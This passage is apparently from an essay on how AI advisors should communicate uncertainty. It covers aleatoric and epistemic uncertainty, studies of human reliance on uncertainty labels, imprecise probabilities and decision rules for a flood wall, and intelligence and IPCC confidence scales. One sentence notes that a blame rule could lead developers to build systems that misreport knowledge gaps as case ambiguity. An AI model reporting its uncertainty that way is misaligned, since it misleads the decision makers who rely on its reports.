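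This deals with the charge of contradiction, because two people with different budgets can correctly label the same uncertainty differently. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms convey a rough intention and remain useful when researchers choose training examples for a model, but they ask authors to define the terms exactly. They mainly object to using the split for chatbots, which can always make an apparently fixed uncertainty reducible by asking the user another question. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of language models, likewise calls the split "too crude" but keeps it as a conceptual foundation, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats an incomplete request as a separate category.

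This defence is harder to apply to an AI advisor. A modeller who calls an uncertainty "aleatory" could normally have gathered the data, but an advisor often can't gather any, even when the council it advises can. An advisor with no way to inspect a dam might sincerely attribute its uncertainty about the dam's condition to chance, although the council could send someone to look tomorrow. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments could reduce, which makes the label explicitly depend on what those experiments are. The label is then informative only if the advisor also says which experiments it has in mind and who could carry them out, and the council no longer needs the label once it has that information.

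### Whether an AI can measure the two parts

Defining the aleatoric and epistemic parts of uncertainty is of little use if the advisor can't estimate them. A common method is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. The average entropy of their predictions serves as the estimate of the aleatoric part, and their disagreement as the estimate of the epistemic part.

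A 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues did the most to damage confidence in methods that separate aleatoric uncertainty (chance) from epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge). Kirchhof and colleagues report that it found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across a wide range of methods, so when one was high, the other usually was too. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for the epistemic estimates. An AI advisor that gave decision makers both estimates would in effect be reporting the same quantity twice.

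A high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that they are wrong, because the true quantities may also be correlated. Rare kinds of spring, for example, may be both more erratic and less well recorded. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, tested this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew how much of the uncertainty was chance and how much came from limited data. The true parts had an average correlation of 0.42. For most of the methods tested, the correlation between the two estimates was between about 0.3 and 0.6, so the parts were less entangled than earlier work had suggested. This softens the 2024 finding but doesn't overturn it, because the tasks all involved predicting quantities, whereas the most striking earlier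 results came from classifying images.

Across 17 methods, the estimates' correlation with the truth still ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part. The epistemic part, which is supposed to show a council what it could learn, is therefore harder to estimate. Every method also came closer to measuring the spread of plausible answers than the full expected error, which includes the predictor's own bias. If all the advisor's models make the same mistake, their answers will agree and the epistemic estimate will be low.

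Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on data about white wines and checked whether a high epistemic estimate picked out red wines. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best methods scored 0.98. But most red wines have very different measurements from white ones. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the best score was 0.67, and the two methods that had done best in the main test scored below 0.55. So an advisor may notice a spring with record snow but miss one in which every measurement is ordinary and only the combination is new.

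Training can also erase the signal. In one of Young's experiments, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 (in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits). The networks had all learned the best single answer, which hedges between the possibilities, so their outputs barely differed. For the coin with two heads or two tails, every network would give heads a 50% chance, and the formula would give the same result as for a fair coin. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes a related effect, in which the epistemic part can vanish as a network grows large.

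*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a better estimator, which learns epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Its epistemic estimate was higher when the model was wrong. Its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but rose with disagreement among the people who had labelled the data. The method could do this only where the dataset recorded that disagreement. River data has no comparable record, because each spring happens only once.

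### How people respond to the two labels

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether people rely differently on AI advice depending on the kind of uncertainty. In the first, 80 US residents each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range for each house and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic), because they considered the technical terms too difficult. Participants had to pass a comprehension check after a tutorial.

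Reliance is how far people move towards the advice. The experimenters measured it by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the original estimate and the middle of the AI's range. A council that moves its flood estimate a third of the way to the AI's gives the advice a weight of one third.

People relied less on wider ranges, but the label made no significant difference (p = 0.95). Reliance seemed to fall somewhat faster under the "knowledge" label as ranges widened, but that result was not significant either (p = 0.08).

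In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices. One group saw only the overall range, while the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight on the advice was 0.475 in the first group and 0.446 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.315). In the second group, a high rating reduced reliance by a similar amount for either kind of uncertainty. When both ratings were "very high", the median participant ignored the advice completely.

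The one apparent effect of the separated display was that participants rejected the advice outright more often when one of the components was high. The difference was significant for the aleatoric component (p = 0.026) and just missed the usual threshold for the epistemic one (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues, who present this as exploratory, suggest that naming the sources leads people to judge advice more critically. Some participants may instead have reacted to an alarming word, since the ratings compared each component only with other cases of the same kind, and "very high" knowledge uncertainty could still be a small share of the total. The study did not measure whether rejecting the advice improved participants' estimates.

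A larger experiment did find a difference between the labels. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied less on advice that mentioned either kind of uncertainty than on advice that mentioned none, but uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced reliance more than uncertainty from limits in the AI's knowledge.

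This is roughly the opposite of what the labels should suggest. If insurance costs are erratic, the same randomness affects a person's guess and the AI's, so it is no reason to prefer the person's. If the AI has seen few similar customers, someone who knows the business has a good reason to trust their own judgement more. The exception is when the "randomness" comes from a factor that the AI didn't measure and the person knows about, such as the state of a house's roof. But participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiments saw only a few basic facts about each house, and they still discounted the AI's advice about equally under either label. In both studies, people seem to have taken either label mainly as a general warning that the advice was poor.

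### What clinicians say they want

Doctors and nurses gave a different impression when asked what they would like to see. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. The survey described an AI that prescribes on its own and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. In one scenario, its confidence was low because several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, it was low because the AI's training data rarely included patients like the one being treated. The survey did not use the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

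About 60% said the two scenarios required a fundamentally different approach to the review, and another 10% saw minor differences. They also wanted different displays:

| What the AI should show | Several drugs defensible | Patients like this rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

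LaRocco and colleagues predicted this pattern. A list of options is still based on relevant data when the evidence is balanced, but when the AI has no relevant data, any recommendation may mislead a clinician who tends to defer to the machine. Even then, fewer than half of the respondents wanted the recommendation withheld, and more than a third still wanted the options. Most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system.

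The survey doesn't contradict the experiments, because they measured different things. The house-price participants could use a label only to decide how far to move their estimate. They couldn't request another valuation or ask which features the AI had missed. The clinicians were choosing what information to receive before making their own decisions, and they have the training to work directly from a patient's data. A distinction may help people decide what to do next even if it doesn't help them decide how far to trust a number.

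The clinicians' answers are also only stated preferences, which can differ from behaviour. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on advice from language models, found that people reported relying more on the AI when shown one structured format, which displayed uncertainty about the relations within an answer. They also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, but they did not agree with the AI more often. Clinicians who ask for competing options might similarly read the list and skip the check it was meant to prompt.

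LaRocco and colleagues also use the distinction to assign blame. They argue that responsibility for a bad outcome falls more naturally on the clinician if the case was ambiguous, and on the developer if the case was beyond the AI's competence. Their survey did not test this. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to build systems that report gaps in their knowledge as ambiguity in the case.

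### Describing the situation instead

The clinicians' answers suggest that "the case is ambiguous" and "I have not seen cases like this" are easier to act on than the technical terms. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies compared the two wordings. Holstein and colleagues gave participants everyday words and a tutorial, and the labels still made little difference. Stating a fact about the patient or the training data, as in LaRocco and colleagues' scenarios, may matter more than avoiding technical vocabulary, since "knowledge uncertainty" only names a category.

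For the flood wall, the advisor could explain its 25% estimate by writing "In past springs with this much snow, the river flooded about one year in four." The council would understand that the records are relevant and that a few more years of them wouldn't reveal whether the river will flood this spring. If the advisor instead explained the same 25% by writing "No spring on record had this much snow, so the estimate extends a trend beyond the data," the council might ask about similar rivers elsewhere or have an engineer examine the dam. A clerk with the river records could check either explanation.

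Any reason an AI gives for its doubt may be plausible but inaccurate, including "I have not seen cases like this." The wine experiment shows that even a good measure can easily miss an unusual combination. The advisor's reason is better supported when it refers to records that the council can open.

A council also shouldn't always want the data without a recommendation, as many of the clinicians did. Doctors can read a chart, but few councillors can turn eighty years of gauge readings into a probability. If the advisor withholds its estimate because the spring is unprecedented, the council must still decide whether the chance of a flood is above 20%, and may have to guess.

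## One probability or a range

Sometimes the evidence seems too thin to support any single probability. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a faster computer with the same evidence would apparently do no better.

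An AI advisor can use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the believer accepts only what all the members agree on. If the members' figures for a flood run from 5% to 30%, the advisor believes a flood is less likely than not, but has no view on whether the chance is above or below 20%.

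The statistician Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important reason to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The philosopher James Joyce argues that someone with incomplete evidence should not spread probability evenly over the possibilities, because an even spread is a precise opinion that the evidence doesn't support.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which people seem to treat thin evidence differently from ample evidence. His first example uses two urns like Keynes's, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the urn with the known proportion.

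No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when betting on black suggests they think the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg's second example has one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair only adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first. Under Savage's theory, an outcome that both options share should make no difference, so the preference should not reverse.

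A range can explain the reversal. The chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, they will prefer red (1/3) to black (0), and "black or yellow" (2/3) to "red or yellow" (1/3). The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a general version of this worst-case rule in 1989.

People disagree about whether these choices are reasonable. Ellsberg observed informally that several thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to them after studying the conflict with Savage's axioms. Many later experiments found the same pattern, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some suggest that it is rarer than people usually assume. People may also suspect that whoever offers a bet on an unknown urn has rigged it. Someone who is free to choose the colour can toss a coin to pick it, which gives exactly a 50%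 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, but a city can't protect itself against an unknown flood risk that way.

### A range for the flood wall

Suppose the advisor reports that the probability of a flood is between 5% and 30%. The wall still costs 40, and a flood without it still costs 200. The council now needs a rule for turning the range into a choice:

| Rule | Figure for no wall | Figure for the wall | Choice |
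|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at the midpoint (17.5%) | 35 | 40 | No wall |
| Expected cost in the worst case (30%) | 60 | 40 | Wall |
| Largest regret | 20 | 30 | No wall |

Regret here is an option's expected cost minus the expected cost of the best option at the same probability. If the true probability is 30%, going without the wall has an expected cost of 60, compared with 40 for building it, so the regret of going without is 20. If the true probability is 5%, building the wall costs 40, compared with an expected 10 for going without, so the regret of building is 30.

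Other rules don't decide between the two options. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* lists several, including E-admissibility, which permits both options here because each is best under at least one probability in the set.

The midpoint and regret rules always agree in a choice like this one, because the two regrets are equal when the midpoint is 20%, but a third option can make them disagree. Suppose the city could buy temporary barriers for 18 that would halve the damage from a flood. At the midpoint their expected cost is 35.5, so doing nothing is still slightly cheaper. In the worst case they cost 48, so the worst-case rule still selects the wall. But their largest regret is only 13, so the regret rule now selects the barriers. The same report would therefore lead the council to three different decisions under three reasonable rules.

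Choosing among the rules is a value judgement. A city that could not recover from a flood has reason to guard against the worst case, while one that makes many such decisions may care more about its average costs. If an advisor reports 5–30% and recommends the wall, it has chosen a rule for the council and should say which one.

The difficulty arises only when the range includes the break-even probability of 20%. With a range of 5–15%, the council would reject the wall under all these rules, and with 25–35% it would build the wall under all of them. So the most useful thing to tell the council about a range is whether it includes 20%.

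### The Abbottabad estimates

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes a March 2011 meeting in which President Obama's advisors gave him widely differing probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information, and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

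Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the four estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95%, average 69%, well above the president's figure. They suggest he gave the low estimates too much weight, perhaps out of caution or because people tend to fall back on fifty-fifty when a question is complicated. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to challenge the evidence, so it arguably deserved less weight. Some people also thought the team leader had become too optimistic about the evidence.

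Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show which estimate was best. The difference between 50% and 69% would have mattered only if the probability needed to justify a raid lay between them. Still, Friedman and Zeckhauser make a good case that the analysts should have weighed the estimates themselves, because a president often doesn't know the people who made them. Similarly, an AI that has compared several river models can usually judge better than the council how much weight each deserves.

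### Whether a range implies a single number

Friedman and Zeckhauser also make the stronger claim that, for choosing among actions, a range of probabilities always implies a single one. In their example, a player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two urns. The chance of red is 40% in one urn and 80% in the other. The player can't tell which is which, so the overall chance of winning is the average, 60%. In the same way, two equally trusted river models that give probabilities of 15% and 35% combine to give 25%.

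A player who acts as though the chance were below 60% gives extra weight to the 40% urn, which contradicts the belief that both urns are equally likely. If the 80% figure is twice as credible as the 40% figure, the weighted average is ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or about 67%.

They add that caution should affect how people value outcomes, not the probabilities. A cautious analyst might lower the estimated chance of finding bin Laden but raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack, and readers couldn't tell what the analyst believed. In the flood wall example, a council that dreads a flood can keep its chance at 17.5% and count the loss as 230 instead of 200, which is enough to justify the wall without raising the chance to 30%.

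The proof is valid, but it assumes that the advisor can say how credible each figure is. Joyce and Walley would deny that the advisor can do this in the hardest cases. Having no reason to prefer one figure to another is different from having reason to think them equally likely. The midpoint also depends on how the advisor expresses the range. The midpoint of 5–30% is 17.5%. The same range can be written as one chance in 20 to one chance in 3.3, and the midpoint of 20 and 3.3 is about 11.7, which gives a probability of 8.6%. A town with a break-even probability of 10% would build at 17.5% but not at 8.6%. Chandler presents a general version of this problem as an objection to single probabilities.

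Midpoints can fail in another way when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the advisor knows only that each of three outcomes has a probability of at most 50%, and that one of them must happen. The range for each is 0–50%, so the midpoints are each 25% and add up to 75% instead of 100%. Weighting the possible sets of probabilities avoids this error, but the advisor then needs to choose the weights.

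Friedman and Zeckhauser could answer, as Savage would, that the council must act as if the chance of a flood were either above or below 20%. That is true, but it doesn't show that the evidence supported either conclusion. An advisor with grounds for weighting the possibilities should do so and report the resulting probability, since the council would otherwise have to guess. Without such grounds, the advisor should say that any single figure depends on an assumption, and name the assumption.

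### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have single probabilities. He doesn't claim that the evidence always picks out the right one, and allows that two rational people might hold different figures on the same evidence. His argument uses two bets on rain, offered one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
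- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both would be foolish. Anyone with a single probability of rain will accept at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%. But permissive rules such as E-admissibility seem to allow someone whose range is 10–80% to refuse A and then refuse B.

The midpoint rule avoids the mistake, but a person with that range must then treat a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as worth exactly $45, just as if they had given rain a single probability of 45%. Elga objects that it is strange for evidence too vague to fix a probability to fix an exact price.

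A person who follows the worst-case rule also avoids refusing both bets, if they think ahead. After accepting A, they would accept B to secure the $5. After refusing A, they would refuse B because its worst case is a loss, and they would end up with nothing, so they accept A. Elga originally said that this rule failed, but he withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He noted another drawback, which is that people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

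The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Roger White. Someone takes a statement you know nothing about. On the heads side of a fair coin they write either the statement or its denial, whichever is true, and on the tails side they write the other. They paint over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%. If you see the statement, the coin landed heads only if the statement is true, so your range for heads becomes 0–100%. The same happens if you see the denial.

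Now suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you look, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After you look, its worst case is a loss of $10, so you would refuse it under the worst-case rule. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. A council that used this rule might prefer not to receive a survey, even a free and accurate one. But for someone with a single probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

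Defenders of ranges have other replies. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), argues that sequences of choices actually support imprecise beliefs once we recognise that our intuitions about rational choice are complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every rule for acting on ranges were flawed, imprecise beliefs might still be right. That is a fair defence of an advisor that reports a range, but the council still has no way to decide.

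### Letting the stakes decide how wide the range should be

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), the philosopher Brian Hill imagines two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the evidence for the other is contradictory. Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient. A single probability can't express this difference, and a single range can do so only by leaving out the shared best guess of two thirds.

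Hill instead uses nested ranges, with more confidence in the wider ones. For the flood, an advisor might report 16–19% with low confidence, 10–25% with medium confidence and 5–30% with high confidence. Under this approach, the higher the stakes, the more confidence decision makers need in a range before they rely on it.

Suppose the city can spend $40,000 on sandbags that would prevent $200,000 of flood damage. The break-even probability is 20%, the same as for the wall. Because little is at stake, the council uses the narrow range. At the top of that range, 19%, the expected loss is $38,000, so the council doesn't buy the sandbags. For the $40 million wall, the council uses the wide range and decides to build under the worst-case rule. People who follow Savage's theory, and count money the way the council does here, would treat the two decisions alike.

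In *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (2019), Hill argues that this approach separates the roles of expert and policymaker. The ranges reflect only the expert's beliefs, and the policymaker decides how much confidence a decision requires. An AI advisor could therefore supply all the ranges without knowing how cautious the council wants to be.

This is the best answer to the problem of the hidden value judgement, but it requires more of both sides. The council must still choose a rule, such as using the worst case or the midpoint. It also has to know what "high confidence" means, and two advisors may use the phrase differently. Hill proposes a common scale for confidence to address this second problem.

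### When sources disagree

A range of 5–30% can come from one advisor with poor records, or from two well-supported river models, one giving 5% and the other 30%. In the second case, the council can ask why the models differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating a wide range as a sign of little evidence, since the range may be wide because two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. Ellsberg also counted conflicting opinions as a source of ambiguity, even where information was plentiful.

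In Smithson's experiments, people tended to prefer two sources that agreed on a vague estimate to two that gave precise but conflicting estimates, even when both pairs conveyed equivalent information. An AI that merges two conflicting sources into one range may therefore make its advice easier to accept while hiding the disagreement, which warns that somebody has probably made a mistake.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the sources have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser show this with two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should presumably give a higher estimate than either of them. If the two facts are independent pieces of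 evidence, Bayes' theorem gives about 84%. An AI that can read both analysts' evidence should combine that evidence instead of averaging their conclusions.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also understate the risk of several things going wrong together. Suppose two engineers agree that a city's two flood pumps would fail independently. One puts the chance of failure at 1/3 for each pump, and the other puts it at 2/3. The average is 1/2 per pump, which suggests a 25% chance that both will fail. But the engineers' figures for a double failure are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, or about 28%. The higher figure makes sense because the failure of one pump is evidence that the pessimistic engineer was right about the other. A council told only that each pump has a 50% chance of failing would therefore underestimate the risk of losing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the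 same numbers to show that averaging doesn't preserve the experts' agreement about independence.

### AI systems that output ranges

Some machine-learning systems produce sets of probabilities directly. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops a neural network that can assign probability to groups of answers as well as to single answers. A network that forecasts floods might give 5% to "flood", 70% to "no flood" and 25% to "either". The chance of a flood is then between 5%, if none of the undecided 25% belongs to "flood", and 30%, if all of it does. The width of the range is meant to show how much the network doesn't know.

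The number of groups grows quickly as possible answers are added. Ten answers form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them. When it has to give one answer, it converts the groups back into ordinary probabilities. Splitting the undecided 25% equally would give a 17.5% chance of a flood, which is again the midpoint. Manchingal also adapted Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, to work this way. The adapted model predicts a set of probabilities for each next word or part of a word, but turns the set into a single distribution before choosing one. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider that step unavoidable for anyone who has to act, although the system can still report the width of the original range.

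In tests on images, the ranges were narrow for the kinds of pictures the network had trained on. For unfamiliar kinds, the width varied from picture to picture, so a narrow range doesn't guarantee that the network has seen similar cases. A language model's uncertainty about the next word is also different from a range for the probability of a flood, because it may only reflect a choice between synonyms. The council would need evidence that the two are related.

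Developers also have to decide how much to penalise a system for giving wide ranges. Manchingal scores systems on their distance from the correct answer and the size of their sets, with an adjustable weight between the two. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can have the property that makes the usual rules reward honest forecasts. A developer who sets a heavy penalty will tend to select a system that gives the council narrow ranges, even when the river records don't justify them.

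## Confidence in an estimate, and how far it might move

An advisor that can settle on one figure, such as 25%, may also want to tell the council its analytic confidence, meaning how sound it thinks the basis for that figure is. US intelligence agencies report confidence separately from likelihood, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Both have had problems with this practice over the years.

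### Two official systems

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysts in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts should report how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They choose likelihood terms from a fixed list, which gives a percentage range for each. Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well they understand the topic. They must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.

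According to a research note from the National Intelligence University (2024), that rule arose because senior officials kept asking what assessments meant when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 the deputy director responsible told analysts to put them in separate statements, and the directive adopted the idea in 2015.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells lead authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for combining them, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. Likelihood has a separate scale, and the note says that confidence "should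 not be interpreted probabilistically".

| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
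| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

A 25% chance of a flood is "unlikely" on both scales. In an intelligence report the word would cover 20–45%, and the city should build at any probability above 20%, the break-even point. In a climate report it would cover 0–33%, which falls on both sides of the break-even point, so the council couldn't tell whether to build. The IPCC's note recommends giving a number or a range when there is enough information to do so.

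The note also limits the likelihood scale to findings in which authors have high or very high confidence, and they needn't state that confidence when they give a probability. It forbids using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Under these rules, an advisor that knew nothing about the old dam upstream couldn't report a 50% chance of the dam failing. It could only describe the evidence as limited.

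### How the scales run together

The intelligence agencies mostly agreed to use three levels of confidence, but not on what the levels measured. According to a National Intelligence University note, all of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that someone was deceiving the analysts. "Moderate" appears to have become the default for most reports. The note attributes much of the confusion to the fact that the same factors, such as good sources, justify both a probability and confidence in it, so readers can't see what the confidence level adds.

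In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a clearer system, with percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material, but dropped it. Forty years later, agencies were still issuing new instructions. The note lists four options (better guidance, a rebuilt concept, a replacement or no change) and includes a question to readers about which they would prefer.

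Climate authors have also had trouble separating confidence from likelihood. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people involved in two of them. Most interviewees saw likelihood as the output of a particular model or statistical study, and confidence as the authors' judgement of a finding. On that view, authors can report that a model gives a 95% probability and still doubt the model. But one interviewee thought "very confident" and "very likely" conveyed about the same level of trust, which would make it contradictory to call a finding very likely but express low confidence in it.

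The IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science judged it "very unlikely", with "medium confidence", that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. That statement breaks the IPCC's own rule that a likelihood needs high confidence, and Directive 203 would forbid it, but it is more informative than the likelihood or the confidence level alone. A planner who worries about extreme warming learns that the IPCC put the chance at no more than 10% and wouldn't rely heavily on that figure, but not how much higher the chance might be.

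Readers lose more information when authors merge evidence and agreement into one confidence rating. In the summaries for policymakers that Janzwood examined, confidence terms made up 79–98% of the uncertainty language, while separate ratings of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared. Many authors convert both "limited evidence, high agreement" and "medium evidence, medium agreement" into "medium confidence". A council that reads "medium confidence" about its river can't tell whether hardly anyone has studied the river, in which case a survey might help, or whether a fair number of studies partly conflict.

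Findings with low confidence also tend to be left out of the summaries. One author told Janzwood that governments ask why they should hear about things the authors aren't confident of. That argument is reasonable for a document with limited space and thousands of readers. It would be a bad practice for a flood advisor, because the warning about the dam would be left out first.

People can also misuse a fixed vocabulary. Governments approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, and *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, describes how the Saudi Arabian delegation at the 2021 session objected to the word "dominant" because it wasn't on the list of calibrated terms. The delegation also often pressed to delete statements that the authors could not quantify. The chapter interprets this as a way to slow the proceedings and cast doubt on the findings.

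The IPCC used the 2010 note for both its fifth and sixth assessments. For the seventh, the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft on physical science between August and October 2026. There is no clear sign yet of a revised note, but researchers have proposed changes. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* finds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could reproduce, and recommends basing them on systematic reviews of the evidence where they exist.

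### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, blame the concept more than the people using it. They argue that "confidence" covers three separate properties of an estimate:

- Reliability of evidence is how far the estimate rests on facts about the case, as opposed to assumptions the analyst started with. A flood estimate from this river's own records is more reliable in this sense than one that simply repeats the regional average.
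- Range of reasonable opinion is how far apart informed people could be about the right figure. Two sound river models that give 15% and 35% leave a fairly wide range.
- Responsiveness is how far the estimate is likely to move if the analyst gets more time and information.

The range of reasonable opinion, reliability and responsiveness can all in principle be expressed as numbers. They describe second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports. An analyst estimating the chance of a flood could spread 100 points of credibility over the possible probabilities, from 0% to 100%. The width of that spread is the range of reasonable opinion. To measure reliability, the analyst would work out what the spread would have been if every hypothesis had started out equally credible, and compare it with the actual spread. Responsiveness depends on a different spread,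 over the probabilities the analyst might report at a later date.

Confidence in an estimate can depend on how much direct evidence supports it, how widely reasonable people disagree about it, and how far further study might move it. The three often go together but don't have to. An analyst estimating the chance that the United States and China will be at war by 2030 has little direct evidence, and reasonable people disagree widely, so confidence should be low by the first two measures. But another month of study would probably leave the estimate where it was, so "low confidence" here gives a decision maker little reason to wait.

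Reliability is the hardest of the three to defend as something a decision maker needs. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that it makes no difference to expected cost, for the reasons Savage gave. They argue for reporting it on ethical and political grounds, because many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence. If the city had to demolish twenty houses to make room for the wall, the owners could fairly ask whether the 25% came from their river or from a regional average. The council would have to answer them differently in each case, even though its calculation would be the same.

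### Iraq and Syria

In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Hardly anyone asked at the time what "high confidence" meant. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, it might have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that the analysts mostly agreed it was 60% likely.

A statement about reliability would have shown that the nuclear claim depended on circumstantial evidence, which analysts had interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. That mattered because the Bush administration defended the invasion as pre-emption, which requires reliable evidence of an imminent threat. A statement about the range of opinion would have drawn attention to the State Department's analysts, who disputed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Their dissent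 was in the document, but critics say nobody conclusively answered it before the government acted. Clearer labels might not have stopped the war, but they would have made it harder to present the intelligence as settled.

Five years later, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a building at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it was a nuclear reactor with a military purpose. But they had found no plant for extracting weapons material and no work on a bomb, so Hayden told the president he could offer the conclusion only "with low confidence". By Hayden's account, Bush replied that this made a pre-emptive strike very difficult to justify, and decided against one.

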